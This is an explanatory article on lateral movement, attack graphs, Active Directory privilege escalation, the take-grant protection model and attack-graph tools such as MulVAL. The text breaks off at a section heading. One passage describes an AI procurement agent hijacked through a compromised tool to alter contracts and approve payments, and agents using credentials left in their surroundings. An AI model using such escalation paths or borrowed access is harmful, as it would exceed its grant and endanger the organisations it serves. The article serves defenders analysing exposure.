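# Lateral movement and attack graphs: how a small grant of system access can grow into broad control

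## How access to one system leads to access to another

In computer security, lateral movement means going from one controlled machine or account to another in the same organisation or a connected one. An intruder usually starts from a *foothold*, the first machine or account they control, which is often very ordinary and rarely the one that matters. The rest of the intrusion consists of using that control to gain more. Some steps also involve *privilege escalation*, gaining stronger rights than the intruder started with. Practitioners draw the possible steps as an *attack graph*, a diagram of machines and accounts in which an arrow from one to another means that whoever controls the first can gain control of the second. Defenders use these graphs to estimate in advance how far a break-in could go. The same estimate now matters for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and accounts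 to pursue a task over many steps.

### Identities, credentials and the machines that hold them

An *identity* is an account that a system recognises, whether it belongs to a person, a program or an AI agent. A *credential* is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key, ticket or token. Microsoft's *Cached and Stored Credentials Technical Overview* distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines what that identity may do. A *grant* is the access that someone has deliberately given an identity.

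Administrator rights are the strongest access ordinarily granted on a single computer. On Windows, members of the Administrators group have "complete and unrestricted access to the computer", according to Microsoft's reference page on security groups. That includes access to the large amount of information the computer stores for other people.

Someone who logs on to a computer can open a shared folder, a mailbox and an internal website after typing a password only once, even though each service requires proof of identity. The machine must therefore hold something that it can present on the user's behalf. Microsoft's *Credentials processes in Windows authentication* explains that a protected Windows process keeps credentials in memory for every user with an active session. These may be an encrypted password, a hash (a fixed-length scramble of the password) or a ticket that proves the user's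 identity to other services. Logging on at the keyboard, logging on by remote desktop and running a scheduled task all leave such credentials on the machine.

Programs also need accounts. A backup program may run overnight, when nobody is there to type a password, so administrators create a *service account* for it, which exists to run software. Windows keeps some of these accounts' passwords on the disk in encrypted form so that they are still available after a restart.

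Encryption gives stored credentials only limited protection. The operating system must be able to decrypt a credential to use it, and according to the technical overview, a malicious user with system-level access can extract it the same way. An administrator of a machine can therefore often act as anyone whose credentials the machine holds. Newer designs reduce this risk. For example, Windows Server 2025 introduced a kind of service account that, by Microsoft's description of service accounts, works only from specified machines, so a stolen password is of little use elsewhere.

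### The central directory

In a small office, each computer can keep its own accounts. A large organisation instead runs a *directory*, a central database of its users, computers and groups. Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview* describes how one logon to the company's directory system, Active Directory, gives a user access to permitted resources anywhere on the network. It also describes servers called domain controllers, which each hold a complete copy of the directory for their *domain*, the accounts and computers that the directory governs. The directory also stores these accounts' password hashes. Microsoft first released Active Directory in 1999, and the US National Security Agency (2024) calls it the most widely used system of its kind in enterprise networks.

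Administrators grant most access through groups, and every member of a group has its rights. Domain Admins is the most important group here. By default, it belongs to the local Administrators group on every computer in the domain, and its members can change who belongs to every other administrative group there. Microsoft's *Appendix B*, a guide to privileged accounts, describes its members as "all-powerful within their domains" and recommends using this membership only in emergencies or for certain domain-wide changes.

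An intruder who takes over one account can therefore end up controlling the whole network. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies warn in *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024) that control of Active Directory brings privileged access to every system and user it manages, and often to cloud services. They attribute much of the danger to hidden relationships between users and systems that organisations overlook but intruders find. To find them, organisations need a way to record how users and systems are related.

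### Nodes, edges and reach

A directed graph consists of *nodes* and *edges*, which are arrows from one node to another. Here the nodes are machines and identities, and an edge from X to Y means that someone who controls X can use it to gain control of Y. An edge may run in only one direction, as when control of an employee's account leads to control of a server but not the reverse. A *path* is a chain of edges, each starting where the previous one ended, and an *attack path* is a path from a starting point to a target.

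The *reach* of a starting node is everything obtainable from it by following edges any number of times. To put that exactly, let V be the set of nodes, E the set of edges and s the starting node. The reach R(s) is the smallest subset S of V that meets two conditions:

- s is in S;
- whenever u is in S and there is an edge from u to v, v is in S as well.

Mathematicians call such a set closed under following edges. The definition must include the word "smallest" because the set of all nodes always meets both conditions and so would be uninformative.

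Take an invented office with six nodes and six edges.

| Edge | Why control passes along it |
|---|---|
| A → B | The clerk's account (A) has administrator rights on the reporting server (B) |
| B → C | The reporting server stores the password of a service account (C) |
| C → D | The service account has administrator rights on the backup server (D) |
| C → E | The service account has administrator rights on the finance server (E) |
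| D → B | The backup server can overwrite any file on the reporting server |
| F → E | The auditor's account (F) has administrator rights on the finance server |

To compute the reach of the clerk's account, start with the set {A} and keep adding every node to which an edge leads from a node already in the set:

- Round 1 adds B, giving {A, B}.
- Round 2 adds C, giving {A, B, C}.
- Round 3 adds D and E, giving {A, B, C, D, E}.
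- Round 4 adds nothing. The only edge out of D leads back to B, and no edge leaves E.

So R(A) = {A, B, C, D, E}. The auditor's account is not in the set because its edge points to the finance server and no edge points back. The procedure always ends because each round before the last adds at least one node, and the graph has a finite number of nodes.

The clerk's permissions do not by themselves determine the clerk's reach. A list of them would have one entry, administrator rights on the reporting server, and in the original office the clerk can reach five nodes. If the auditor logs on to the finance server at its keyboard, that server then holds the auditor's credentials. This adds an edge E → F and extends the clerk's reach to all six nodes, although nobody has been granted new permissions. If administrators instead remove the service account's password from the reporting server, the edge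 B → C disappears and the clerk's reach shrinks to {A, B}. An edge like B → C, through which many attack paths run, is a *choke point*.

### Lambert's terminal server

John Lambert, who founded Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Center, wrote an essay for practitioners in April 2015 titled *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*. He wrote that defenders have inventories of their assets, sorted by workload and business function, but must defend assets that are connected by security relationships. An intruder lands somewhere among them and explores.

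Lambert's example begins with a terminal server, a shared machine where hundreds of people log on and work remotely. Whoever controls it can collect many users' credentials as they log on. Among them are User46, an administrator on the workstation Machine2821, and User128, an administrator on the workstation Machine115. Controlling those workstations gives the attacker the credentials of two more users, User1 and User34, who are both administrators on the machine that Lambert labels the High Value Asset.

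The distance is four edges: from terminal server to user, from user to workstation, from workstation to a second user, and from that user to the target. Paths typically alternate between machines and identities in this way, because an intruder who controls a machine can take the credentials of the people who use it, then use each credential to enter the machines on which its owner has rights. Repeating this step produces an *identity snowball*. Someone who inspected only the High Value Asset would find User1 and User34 among its administrators, which may be entirely proper, and would find no trace of the terminal server. Removing User1 would not help much, because the route through User34 would remain.

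Lambert concludes that everything a valuable machine depends on must be protected as thoroughly as the machine itself. He illustrates this again with Bob, an administrator who manages a domain controller from his workstation. If the workstation is less well protected than the domain controller, an intruder can use it to take over the domain controller. Other people also have administrator rights on Bob's workstation and routinely log on to other machines, so those machines need the same protection.

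Lambert calls such a group of assets, which all need the same level of protection, an equivalence class. The term is looser here than in mathematics, since in his example the terminal server leads to the High Value Asset but nothing leads back. The members can be found by computing reach backwards, starting from the target and repeatedly adding every node with an edge into the set. In the six-node office, the backward set of the finance server contains all six nodes, including the clerk's account.

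Taken literally, this would require many organisations to guard nearly everything as closely as their most valuable machine. The practical alternative is to cut edges, and most of Lambert's advice aims to do that by having fewer administrators, granting rights only for as long as a job requires, and partitioning the network. The six agencies recommend a stricter version for what practitioners call *Tier 0*, the accounts and machines that give whoever controls them control of the whole identity system. Tier 0 accounts should never expose their credentials to machines of a lower tier. A domain administrator who follows that rule never logs on to the shared terminal server, so there is no edge from the server to the administrator's account.

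Security tools belong on the map too. Lambert's February 2016 follow-up, *How InfoSec Security Controls Create Vulnerability*, describes scanners that look for weaknesses using an account with administrator rights on every machine in the network. One team may run the scanner, another may have administrator rights to patch it or back it up, and a third may manage the computers used to operate it. All three teams then have a path to the whole network.

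### A list of permissions and a map of reach

Microsoft's documentation shows how members of a group can gain more power than the group's assigned rights suggest. Active Directory has three top administrative groups with different default rights. For example, only Domain Admins have administrator rights on all the ordinary computers in a domain, while Enterprise Admins have none there. But a member of any of the three groups can alter the directory to join the other two, so *Appendix B* advises treating all three as effectively equivalent. Members of another group, Backup Operators, cannot change the membership of any administrative group, but they can replace files on domain controllers, so Microsoft counts them as service administrators.

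Miller and Shapiro drew a scholarly version of this distinction before Lambert's essay, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). They separated *permission*, meaning what a program may do to the objects it can directly access, from *authority*, meaning all the effects it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with others. If Alice may read a file that Bob may not, but she may talk to Bob and sends him copies, then Bob has authority to read the file but not permission. Their everyday example is a Solitaire game, which needs only to draw in its own window and perhaps save a score, but runs on common operating systems with all the authority of the person playing it. They wrote that it is unclear whether the old principle of "least privilege" calls for least permission or least authority, and that the difference between the two is enormous.

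Reasoning only from the arrangement of permissions gives a cautious outer limit on what Bob could access. It can reliably show that he could not get a file, but otherwise it shows only that he might. The limit is cautious because it assumes that every program along the way is hostile. If Alice were a program that could read the file but only ever told Bob its length, he would never see the contents, though the graph would still show a path. Knowing how the intermediaries behave can tighten the limit.

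Real maps can also leave out paths that exist. Lambert points out that an unpatched server creates new edges, and that a person who uses the same password in two separate domains creates a link between them that appears in neither one's records. A finding that no path exists is therefore only as reliable as the list of edges behind it. Reach also doesn't measure how long a path takes to follow, how much skill it requires, or whether anyone would notice. Even so, Lambert argues in a later essay, *Changing the physics of cyber defense*, that defenders need the graph because it makes certain questions easy to ask, such as whether someone can get from a given identity to a given piece of infrastructure. Mapping tools such as BloodHound now let people ask that question about real directories.

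AI agents act with their own access grants or with authority borrowed from a user. This access tends to be broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that connects to a code-hosting service with a common type of access token and can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository open to its user. A read-only token for a single repository would be safer, but the user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. An agent may also have access that was never explicitly granted. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes cloud environments where an agent can use keys and tokens that are present in its surroundings.

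An intruder can also gain access through an AI agent. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and the same five partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which includes an invented scenario about an agent that handles procurement. The organisation gives the agent access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An intruder then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Parisel (2026) concludes more generally, in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, that each permission in such a chain may look innocuous while the chain does not, and that "What can this identity access?" is too narrow a question because agents can influence one another. His model maps exposure and does not predict what any agent will do, so it would take evidence from real networks and real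 agents to show whether anyone can judge what an agent given a small grant could come to control from the list of its permissions.

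## The take-grant model: proving whether a right can spread

Computing the clerk's reach in the six-node office was easy because the edges stayed the same. In a working system they change constantly as people share files, create accounts and delegate tasks, and one change can make another possible. The *safety question* is whether any sequence of changes could give a particular user a particular right, given who holds which rights now and the rules for changing those rights.

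### Why no general method exists

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every access system, whether a right can spread. They described a system by a table called the access matrix, with a row for every *subject*, an active party such as a running program, and a column for everything a subject may have rights over. Each cell lists the rights that one subject has over one thing. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then carries out a short list of steps, such as adding a right, deleting one or creating a new subject. A typical command lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it.

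A single command is very simple and contains no loops. But commands can follow one another in any order and without limit, and together they can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and rewrites symbols along an endless tape, one cell at a time. The imitation works as follows:

- Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and owns the subject that stands for the next cell.
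- The symbol written in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
- One further right marks the cell that the machine is reading and the state that the machine is in.
- Each possible move of the machine becomes a command. If the machine runs past the last cell it has used, the command creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the machine's final state then appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can predict whether this will happen for every Turing machine. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every access system could make that prediction, so it cannot exist.

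The 1976 proof concerns whether a right can appear anywhere new in the table. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper but upheld this theorem. They also proved that it holds for the narrower question of whether a specific subject can gain a specific right over a specific object.

It can still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one step, though they admitted that such systems are "not terribly realistic". For example, no command in such a system could both create a file and make somebody its owner. The question can also be answered if nothing new can be created, but doing so probably takes exponential time. According to Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Harrison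 and Ruzzo later showed that no general algorithm exists even if nobody can delete anything and each command checks at most two rights. An algorithm does exist if each command makes only one check and nobody can delete anything.

### Four rules

The other way forward was to fix in advance a set of rules simple enough to analyse. Jones, Lipton and Snyder took this approach in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976), two months after the negative result appeared. Their take-grant model represents a system as a graph whose nodes are either subjects, which can act, or passive objects, such as files. An edge from x to y is labelled with the rights that x has over y. An edge can represent as little as permission to read a file, whereas an edge in an attack graph always represents a way to gain control.

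Two of the rights, *take* and *grant*, let a subject copy rights. A subject x with the take right over y can copy any right that y holds. The grant right, a narrower use of "grant" than elsewhere, lets x give y a copy of any right that x holds. The graph can change in only four ways, and a subject must start each change.

| Rule | What must already be true | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Take | x has take over y, and y has some right over z | x gains that right over z |
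| Grant | x has grant over y, and x has some right over z | y gains that right over z |
| Create | Nothing | A new node appears, and x has whatever rights over it x chooses |
| Remove | x has some right over y | x loses that right over y |

Under these rules, no node can gain a right over an existing node unless some node already has that right over it. The remove rule never helps a right spread, because no rule requires a right to be absent.

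### How rights travel against the arrows

Suppose that x and y are both subjects, x has take over y, and x can read a file z. The arrow between them favours x, who can copy everything y has, while y has no rights over x at all. Yet if the two cooperate, y can obtain the right to read z in four steps:

1. y creates a new node v, with take and grant over it.
2. x takes from y the right to grant to v.
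3. x grants v the right to read z.
4. y takes the right to read z from v.

The new node serves as a drop box. At first only y can use it, but x can copy y's right to put things in it.

A grant edge can be reversed in much the same way. If x has grant over y, and y can read z, then x creates a drop box and grants y the right to put things in it. y grants the box the right to read z, and x takes that right from the box. Bishop concludes more generally in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that between two cooperating subjects, neither the direction of the edge nor the choice between take and grant matters.

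This leads to a simple theorem for graphs that contain only subjects. A subject p can obtain a right over q exactly when some subject s already has that right and a chain of take or grant edges, pointing in any direction, connects p to s. Subjects can pass the right along the chain one edge at a time, using a drop box wherever an edge points the wrong way. Creating more nodes doesn't help if no chain exists, because a new node is at first connected only to its creator and so cannot join two separate parts of the graph.

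In an attack graph, an intruder can move only in the direction of the arrows, because the intruder can't expect help from the machine under attack. The take-grant model assumes that everyone helps, so the direction of the arrows doesn't matter.

### Islands and bridges

Passive objects cannot create drop boxes or start any other change, so a path that runs through objects works only if the subjects at its two ends can carry out every step themselves.

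An *island* is a largest possible group of subjects connected to one another by take or grant edges with no objects in between. Any right that one member holds, every other member can obtain. A *bridge* is a path between two subjects, usually through objects, along which the two can pass a right. It must have one of two forms:

- All its edges are take edges pointing the same way. The subject at the start can take its way along the path until it has take over the subject at the far end.
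- It has exactly one grant edge, pointing either way, and any take edges on either side lead from the end subjects towards it. Each subject takes its way inwards, after which one can put a right where the other can collect it.

A path on which two subjects each have take over the same object is not a bridge, because neither can put rights into the object for the other to take. Two subjects who both have only grant over an object can't pass rights through it either, because neither can take out what the other puts in.

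If the holder or the recipient of the right is an object, some subject must act for it. A subject can collect the right from the holder if a chain of take edges leads from the subject to the holder. A subject can deliver the right to the recipient if a path of zero or more take edges followed by one grant edge leads from the subject to the recipient.

The full theorem, which Snyder (1980) restates in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, puts these pieces together. If p does not already have a right over q, it can obtain it exactly when all of these conditions hold:

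- some node s has the right over q;
- there is a subject p′ that either is p or can deliver to p;
- there is a subject s′ that either is s or can collect from s;
- p′ and s′ are in the same island, or a chain of islands and bridges connects them.

All four conditions concern the current graph, so a program can check them without exploring possible future graphs. It can search outwards from one party and record, at each node, which stage of a permitted path it has reached. There are only a few possible stages, so it examines each edge a small, fixed number of times. The running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges, even though subjects can create new nodes forever.

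### An invented example

The model grew out of work on *capability systems*, in which a right is like a ticket that gives its holder the access written on it. An object such as a folder can store tickets. For example, an office might have three people, Ana, Ben and Chen, and three objects.

| Edge | Right |
|---|---|
| Ana → Ben | grant |
| Ben → shared folder | take |
| Chen → shared folder | grant |
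| Chen → vault | take |
| Vault → payroll file | read |

Can Ana ever read the payroll file? She has one right, which is to give things to Ben, and it seems to lead away from the payroll. But the four conditions hold. The vault has the right to read the file, and Chen can collect from the vault. Ana and Ben form an island, and Chen forms another alone. The path from Ben through the shared folder to Chen is a bridge, because Chen can put tickets in the folder and Ben can take them out. So the answer is yes, and seven steps are enough:

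1. Chen takes the read right from the vault.
2. Chen grants it to the shared folder.
3. Ben takes it from the folder.
4. Ana creates a drop box, with take and grant over it.
5. Ana grants Ben the right to put things in the box.
6. Ben grants the read right to the box.
7. Ana takes it out.

If Chen had take instead of grant over the shared folder, with everything else unchanged, nobody could put anything in the folder. There would be no bridge, and Ana could never obtain the right, whatever the three of them did.

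Suppose the office replaces the folder with a program that can act on its own, and keeps the same edges. The folder's node becomes a subject, all four subjects form one island, and Ana can now obtain the right. Whether a right can spread can therefore depend on which things count as active, and that isn't always obvious. In *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop gives the example of a segment of memory, which might be an object while unused and a subject while the computer executes it.

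### Theft

The sharing theorem assumes that everyone cooperates, including those who already hold the right. An owner usually wants to know whether the right can spread even if those holders refuse to grant it. Snyder therefore defined theft as a subject obtaining a right it did not have at the start, without any original holder granting that right to anyone.

A thief who is a subject can steal a right exactly when the thief can obtain the take right over some node that holds it. The thief can then copy the stolen right without the holder doing anything. Otherwise, the right can spread beyond its original holders only if one of them grants it. Testing for theft also takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

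In the first version of the office, Ana can steal the right to read the payroll file. Only the vault holds that right at the start, and Chen, who has a take right over the vault, can pass the take right to Ana along the same route as before. Chen has to help but does not count as an owner, because Chen did not start with the read right. If Chen, rather than the vault, held the read right at the start, Ana could still get it if Chen passed it on, but could not steal it. Nobody has a take right over Chen, so Chen could protect the file by refusing.

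The definition only forbids owners from granting the right itself. They may still assist in other ways, and in one of Snyder's examples the theft cannot happen unless the owner grants the thief a take right over some other node. Snyder allowed this because an owner "could be duped into participating", but he accepted that a stricter definition, in which owners do nothing, would be equally reasonable. Under his definition, an owner who guards a file carefully can still enable a thief to gain a right to it by granting a right over something that looks unrelated.

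### Counting the conspirators

A right that can spread only if forty people cooperate is less worrying than one that a single person can obtain alone. Snyder used the term *conspiracy* for the number of subjects who must start at least one step, and showed how to find the smallest such number.

To find the smallest possible conspiracy, an analyst first lists, for each subject, the subject itself and every node it can deliver to or collect from. Two subjects can deal directly if their lists share a node through which a right can pass. They cannot if both can only collect from the shared node, or both can only deliver to it. If that node is a subject, it can help, but it counts as another conspirator. The analyst then draws a second graph that links the subjects who can deal directly. The size of the smallest conspiracy is the number of subjects on the shortest chain from the recipient's side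 to the holder's side, counting both ends.

In the first version of the office, Ana's list contains Ana and Ben. Ben's contains Ben and the shared folder. Chen's contains Chen, the folder and the vault. Ben's list overlaps with both of the others, but Ana's and Chen's do not overlap, so all three must act.

If Ana has take over Ben instead of grant, the answer to the sharing question stays the same, but the smallest conspiracy shrinks to two people, Ana and Chen. Ana can copy Ben's take right over the folder and then take whatever Chen puts in it, while Ben does nothing. The difference between take and grant therefore matters a lot to someone with few accomplices, although it disappears when everyone cooperates.

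The same point led to a criticism of the 1976 paper. Harrison and colleagues advised users to delete trusted subjects from the table before testing whether a right could leak, since those subjects would not misuse their powers. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call this incorrect because others may use a trusted subject as an intermediary even if it never starts anything. Ana can use Ben this way when she has the take right over him.

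Finding the shortest chain is quick, but Snyder's method for building the second graph compares every pair of subjects, so the work grows with the square of their number. He left open whether there is a faster way, and also how to work out afterwards who must have taken part, which is harder because conspirators can remove the rights they used.

### What a yes or a no is worth

A yes from the sharing test means that some sequence of steps can spread the right. Like reach, it doesn't account for time, effort or detection, or for what would persuade Chen to help. In a large organisation where most people are connected somehow, the test may return yes for almost every pair, which would make it little help in deciding which risks to deal with first. The theft and conspiracy results are more informative because they don't assume that everyone cooperates. An intruder who has taken over one account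 is closest to a conspiracy of one. But even these results only describe what subjects could do under the rules, and don't give the probability that they will do it.

Miller and Shapiro think this kind of analysis, which treats every program as hostile, has done some harm because it led researchers to "prove" that capability systems could not withdraw a right once someone had given it out. Programmers had been withdrawing rights for years, using programs that controlled access on the owner's behalf. Their criticism casts doubt on a finding that a right can spread, but not on a finding that it can't.

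A "no" answer has a different weakness, which Bishop and Snyder (1979) identified in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*. The original rules track rights, but information can spread even when rights don't, as when Alice sent Bob copies of a file. In the paper's more elaborate example, Charlie copies a private file into a mailbox he shares with another user, Baker. A third user, Abel, has the take right over Baker and so can copy Baker's right to read the mailbox. Charlie may believe he is writing only to Baker while Abel reads everything. Bishop and Snyder added four more rules to trace such flows, and found that tests for them also run in linear time. This extended test is the relevant one for anyone worried about a leak of payroll data.

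### Whether real systems fit

Take-grant analysis is fast because the model's four rules are fixed, but researchers have disagreed about how much of the real world those rules can describe. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concluded that, with proper extensions, the model can find security flaws in existing systems. When Bishop tried to express several realistic security policies in the model, he found that some of them required changes to the rules. One was complete isolation, under which no subject can pass rights or information to another, so there can be no bridge between any two subjects. The ordinary create rule, however, lets a subject create a second subject and keep the take right over it, which is already a bridge. A system that enforces isolation must therefore restrict creation in a way that the basic model does not.

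Li and Tripunitara call it a "myth" that the safety question is unanswerable in ordinary systems, where the owner of a file decides who may use it. They think the myth arose because people equated such systems with the very general one in the 1976 proof. They gave an algorithm that answers the question for the Graham-Denning scheme, an early owner-controlled design, in time proportional to the cube of the input's size. This is slower than the take-grant test but still practical for systems of moderate size. It also shows that efficient answers do not depend on take-grant's particular rules, since the Graham-Denning scheme has features that take-grant lacks, such as a requirement that every ordinary subject have exactly one owner.

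Some designers of real systems have still found the model useful. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, maintain a version called *An Abstract Take/Grant Security Model* and use it to study concepts behind the kernel's protection mechanisms. It is written for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Even if the rules fit the design perfectly, an intruder who exploits a programming error can gain a right that no rule would have given them, and the take-grant graph has no edge to represent this. Bishop distinguishes a *safe* model, in which a right cannot spread, from a *secure* system, which must also implement that model correctly. He adds that proofs of safety are far more common than proofs of security because it is so hard to show that an implementation is correct.

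## Attack graphs computed from software flaws and network rules

Many intrusions depend on programming errors. In the late 1990s researchers began to write these errors as rules, so that a computer could work out how an intruder might combine them. Organisations already used scanners to look for known flaws, but in 1998 Phillips and Swiler objected in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* that scanners worked through a "laundry list" on each machine and ignored the network as a whole.

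Phillips and Swiler's design takes three inputs. Attack templates describe generic steps and the conditions each requires, such as a certain version of an operating system. A configuration file describes the network's machines and connections, and an attacker profile lists the assumed intruder's skills, tools and physical access. A program builds the graph by matching the templates against the other two inputs, for example by working backwards from a target. Every path through the graph is an attack, and some may be new because a path can join steps from several known attacks. Phillips and Swiler had not yet generated a graph of realistic size, and they warned that the templates and configuration file would be very valuable to an attacker.

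### Steps with several conditions

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) represents both the network and the possible attacks on it in Datalog, a simple logical language of facts and rules. Scanner results, firewall settings and user accounts become facts. Each rule gives a conclusion that follows when all of its conditions hold. One rule, roughly, is that if a machine runs a network service with a certain kind of flaw, and an intruder can send traffic to that service, then the intruder controls the account that the service runs under. The conclusion is a new fact, which may satisfy a condition of another rule. Because the rules describe kinds of attack, a newly reported flaw usually requires new facts but no new rules.

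To find an intruder's reach, let F₀ be the set of facts that hold at the start. Each round adds the effects of every rule whose conditions are already in the set:

Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ ∪ {effects of every rule whose conditions are all in Fₙ}

The computation stops when a round adds nothing new, as in the six-node office. The undecidability result of Harrison and colleagues does not apply because the set of machines and accounts is fixed.

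Suppose an office has the following rules, and every account in it has a network route to the finance server.

| Rule | Conditions, all required | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A copy of the directory's encrypted backup; the backup key | Administrators' credentials |
| 2 | Administrators' credentials; a network route to the finance server | Control of the finance server |
| 3 | Control of the finance server | The payroll records |

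An account must be able to both copy the backup and read the key to gain anything, since the backup is unreadable without the key. A support account with both permissions obtains the administrators' credentials in round 1, the finance server in round 2 and the payroll records in round 3.

This could not happen in the six-node office, where every edge starts from a single node. In such a graph, two permissions held together reach only what one or the other reaches alone, so a reviewer could safely check permissions one at a time. Here, a reviewer who did that would approve both permissions and miss the danger. An account with 100 permissions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, but nobody has to test these separately, because a single computation that starts from all 100 permissions covers every combination.

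A flaw can also matter less than it seems if exploiting it requires other conditions to hold. Ou and colleagues tried MulVAL on part of a real network with about 700 users, where the scanner found four known flaws on the workstations. An outsider could use only one of them, because the other three required an account on the machine. The administrators patched the first and left the others to avoid restarting machines that ran for months at a time. Their decision relied on trusting everyone who had an account, and a single stolen password would have given an outsider the access needed to exploit the other three flaws.

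### The cost of listing every state

Sheyner and colleagues took a different approach in 2002, in a paper that Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. Each node in their graph describes the whole network at one moment, including what access the intruder has, which machines trust one another and whether an alarm has sounded. An edge is a single attack step that turns one such state into another. They found the states with a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can enter a forbidden state. An ordinary model checker returns one example of how this can happen, but they modified theirs to return every way it can happen.

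This representation handles joint conditions easily, since each state records everything that holds at once. But the number of states can be huge, because *n* yes-or-no facts can combine in 2ⁿ ways. If ten machines each have a flaw that an intruder can use at any time, there are 1,024 combinations of captured machines, and 3,628,800 orders in which to capture all ten. With 20 machines there are over a million combinations.

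The first example in the 2002 paper had two target machines and four types of attack. Each state took 91 bits to describe, but only 101 of the 2⁹¹ conceivable states could occur, and the tool finished in about five seconds. Sheyner and colleagues then added two machines, four types of attack and several new flaws. The graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, and took two hours to build. Much of that time went to an inefficient graph-building program; the model checking took only five minutes. The size of the graph was also a problem. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried the tool on ten machines with five flaws each, and it produced 10 million edges.

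### Assuming that access is never lost

Also in 2002, Ammann and colleagues proposed avoiding the explosion in combinations by assuming *monotonicity*, meaning that an intruder never loses access by gaining more. The program can then ignore the order of independent steps, and any fact it derives stays true. For the ten machines above, it records ten captures instead of 1,024 combinations. The take-grant model has a similar property.

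Under this assumption the work is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Ammann's theoretical limit is the number of possible attack steps times the square of the number of conditions. Ou, Boyer and McQueen reasoned that both numbers could grow as N² in a network of N machines, which gives a limit of N⁶. At that rate, doubling the network would multiply the work by 64. Ou and his colleagues called the estimate very conservative, but it was still the best available when Lippmann and Ingols (2005) surveyed the field in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*. Lippmann and Ingols found that nobody had yet analysed a network of more than 20 machines.

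MulVAL relies on the same assumption but took much less time than that limit allows. Its computing time roughly quadrupled when the number of machines doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, which fits growth of about N². Listing the attack paths was harder, because even a small set of facts can contain exponentially many paths. An early version of MulVAL listed each path separately and had this problem on a real network of 20 machines. The 2006 version avoids it by drawing each fact and each step only once, in a graph where any one step can establish a fact but every condition of a step must hold. Ingols, Lippmann and Piwowarski (2006) used another compact type of graph, which grows almost in proportion to the size of a typical network. Their prototype found a previously unknown configuration error in a working network of more than 250 machines.

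| Method | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model checker, whole states | 2 target machines | About 5 seconds |
| Model checker, whole states | 4 target machines | 2 hours |
| Model checker, whole states | 10 machines, 5 flaws each | About 15 minutes |
| MulVAL (2005) | 200 simulated machines | 0.22 seconds |
| MulVAL (2005) | 1,000 simulated machines | 3.85 seconds |
| MulVAL (2005) | 2,000 simulated machines | 15.8 seconds |
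| Prototype of Ingols and colleagues | Over 50,000 simulated machines | Under 4 minutes |

These times come from different computers and cover different tasks, so only the large differences between them are informative. The MulVAL times also exclude the scan, which took about four minutes on a typical machine, although all the machines could run it at the same time.

### When access is lost

Real intruders do lose access. Suppose an intruder steals the backup key on Monday, the administrators replace it on Tuesday, and the intruder copies the new backup on Wednesday. The intruder never holds a matching key and backup, but a monotonic computation treats the key as permanent and wrongly includes the payroll records in the intruder's reach. It also overstates the intruder's reach if someone notices the intruder on Tuesday and closes the account.

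Listing whole states avoids this mistake. Sheyner and colleagues recorded in each state whether the alarm had sounded, so they could search for only those attacks that reached the target without setting it off. In their example, the detection system watched traffic from outside but not traffic between the two target machines, so an intruder who got into the first machine undetected could attack the second without being detected either.

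Monotonic methods can also miss attacks. Lippmann and Ingols point out that Ammann's method needs a list of which machines can contact which before it starts. It therefore cannot represent an intruder who takes over a firewall and changes its rules to open new routes.

Researchers disagreed about how much this matters. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* calls methods that assume monotonicity "unable to represent real-world situations". Responding to such concerns in general, Ou, Boyer and McQueen argued that nearly all attacks have their causes in the configuration, and that even a non-monotonic attack can be treated as monotonic if one ignores the low-level details of how it happens. Their argument is convincing for an administrator deciding which settings to fix, because a weak setting should be fixed even if an intruder might be caught before using it. It is much less convincing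 for estimating how far an intruder would get before being stopped.

### A test against real attackers

In practice, bad input data may be a bigger problem than monotonicity. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with what human attackers achieved. They believed this was the first such test of any attack graph analysis tool. They set up 199 target machines in eight fictitious organisations, ran a commercial scanner on them and fed the results to MulVAL. Two teams of Swedish security specialists then attacked the networks for two days.

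The attackers took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for machines it had classed as possible. The low rate on the "possible" machines does not necessarily mean that MulVAL was wrong about them, since the teams had little time and a path may exist without anyone using it. But every captured "impossible" machine is a clear error. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blamed the scanner's inaccuracy and the way MulVAL interpreted information about flaws. Earlier research had found that scanners detect only about half of the flaws in a network.

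The networks were not entirely typical, because their software was more out of date than most organisations' and the simulated office workers clicked every link and opened every attachment. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat "no path found" as proof of safety, even when the logic is sound.

### Choosing what to remove

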